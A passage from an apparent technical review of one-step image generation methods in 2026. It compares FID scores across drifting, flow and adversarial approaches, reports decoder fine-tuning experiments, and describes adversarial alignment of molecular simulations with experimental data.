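The method also depends on a pretrained encoder. Changing only the encoder lowered a B/2 generator's FID from 8.46 to 3.36, and Deng and colleagues could not get drifting to work on ImageNet without one. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the drift vanishes in high dimensions when the samples are widely scattered, whereas a good encoder brings similar images close together. When they trained on latents from a pretrained encoder, they needed no extra feature network and reached an FID of 1.48 after 16 epochs of distillation.

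In low dimensions, the problem seems to disappear. Deng and colleagues applied drifting to robot control without an encoder, and their one-step policy did about as well as a 100-step diffusion policy. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) describes a way to learn the features during training instead of using pretrained ones. On CIFAR-10 this lowered FID from 124.94 to 12.81, better than the 28.59 of SNGAN, an older GAN. But it also brings back a second component that changes during training, which pretrained features had removed.

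### The scores in late 2026

| Method | What guides the generator | One-step FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | discriminator | 2.30 |
| Adversarial flow, XL/2 | discriminator | 2.38 |
| Adversarial flow, 112 layers | discriminator | 1.94 |
| iMeanFlow, XL/2 | average velocity of a flow | 1.72 |
| Scalable Beckmann map, XL | endpoints of a flow | 1.6 |
| Drifting, L/2 | samples in a pretrained feature space | 1.54 |
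| W-Flow, XL/2 | samples in a pretrained feature space | 1.29 |
| Priming-L | pretraining, then distribution matching | 1.19 |
| TDAC, XL/2 | samples in a pretrained feature space | 1.05 |

TDAC is Liang and colleagues' method, and most of the other figures come from their comparison. Priming-L, from *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026), outputs pixels directly. The Beckmann map, from *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation* (Unneberg, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is trained using the fact that all points on the same flow line must end at the same image. It uses no teacher model or feature loss, but it still benefits indirectly from pretraining because it works on latents from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder.

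The ranking at the top of this table should not be taken too literally. Five of these nine generators have a better FID than real photographs, which score 1.68. Some of the encoders also resemble Inception, the network used to compute FID. Deng and colleagues' best encoder was fine-tuned to classify ImageNet, as Inception was, which could improve the generator's score. Yang and colleagues went furthest, training a one-step generator directly on Inception features and reaching 0.72. It is safer to conclude that methods without a trained opponent have caught up with adversarial ones than that they are better by the margins shown.

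### Swapping the discriminator in one pipeline

The methods in the table differ in architecture, training length and features, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of the discriminator. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a controlled comparison.

Many generators produce a compressed code, or latent, which a decoder turns into an image. The decoder has trained only on latents of real images, but in use it receives generated ones, and a small classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned just the decoder so that decoded images matched real ones in DINOv2's feature space. A second loss kept it close to the original decoder on real latents. They then changed how they measured the mismatch and left the rest of the pipeline alone:

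| Measure of mismatch | FID | Distance in CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| Original decoder | 13.32 | 51.4 |
| Learned discriminator | 12.36 | 42.4 |
| MMD | 12.68 | 41.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 12.79 | 41.8 |

The discriminator gives the best FID, while the two fixed formulas do better on CLIP distance, which was not used in training. All three improve on the original decoder by much more than they differ from each other. Where the loss was applied mattered more than which of the three was used. Matching decoded real latents instead of generated ones worsened FID to 13.59.

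The two methods differed more on a text-to-image model. The discriminator lowered FID from 34.73 to 23.55, while MMD lowered it to 28.35. But a model that predicts human preferences ranked the MMD images above the originals 67% of the time, and the discriminator's images above them only 48% of the time.

This was an easy test for the discriminator because it consisted of small trainable layers on top of a frozen DINOv2, and the decoder could change the texture and colour of the image but not its content. The experiment shows that a learned discriminator adds little when good features are already available, but not what would happen if both networks had to learn from scratch. It also leaves open the comparison with cooperative training, because none of the three measures uses a density model.

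### Aligning simulations with experiments

Some problems have no suitable features or formula to start from. *Bridging the Simulation-to-Experiment Gap with Generative Models using Adversarial Distribution Alignment* (Nelson, Kreiman and colleagues, 2026) addresses one such problem, in modelling molecules and proteins. A simulator can provide the position of every atom but relies on approximations. Experiments measure the real system but reveal only part of it, such as a noisy image of a protein. The paper aims to adjust a generative model trained on simulations until its predicted measurements have the same distribution as the real ones.

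Many different models would satisfy this, so Nelson and colleagues look for the one closest to the original in KL divergence. For a single type of measurement, the solution has a formula:

new probability of a state = old probability × (real density of its measurement) / (simulated density of its measurement).

If a simulated protein is folded 70% of the time but the experiment finds 50%, the correction makes every folded state 5/7 as likely and every unfolded state 5/3 times as likely. With several types of measurement, the same calculation needs their joint distribution, but experiments often measure each type separately and so provide only separate sets of samples.

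Nelson and colleagues train a critic for each type of measurement, as in a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. Each critic needs only samples and learns which differences matter. Matching averages, such as the mean and variance of each measurement, would generally take infinitely many averages to match a full distribution, and even a limited set grows quickly. A measurement with 100 numbers has about 4.6 million averages of products of up to four of them. The training loop generates states, computes their measurements, and updates the critics and the generative model in turn, while the KL term holds the model near the simulator.

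They prove that this game has an equilibrium with a unique generated distribution, and that measurements of this distribution approach the real ones as the weight on the critics grows. The proof assumes ideal critics and does not show that training reaches the equilibrium. In their experiments on synthetic, molecular and protein data, alignment improved as they added more types of measurement.

MMD also needs only samples, so a lack of densities alone doesn't make an adversary necessary. The case for an adversary is stronger when nobody knows in advance which similarities matter. Pretrained encoders now provide much of that knowledge for photographs, which helps explain why photograph generators can be trained without an adversary.
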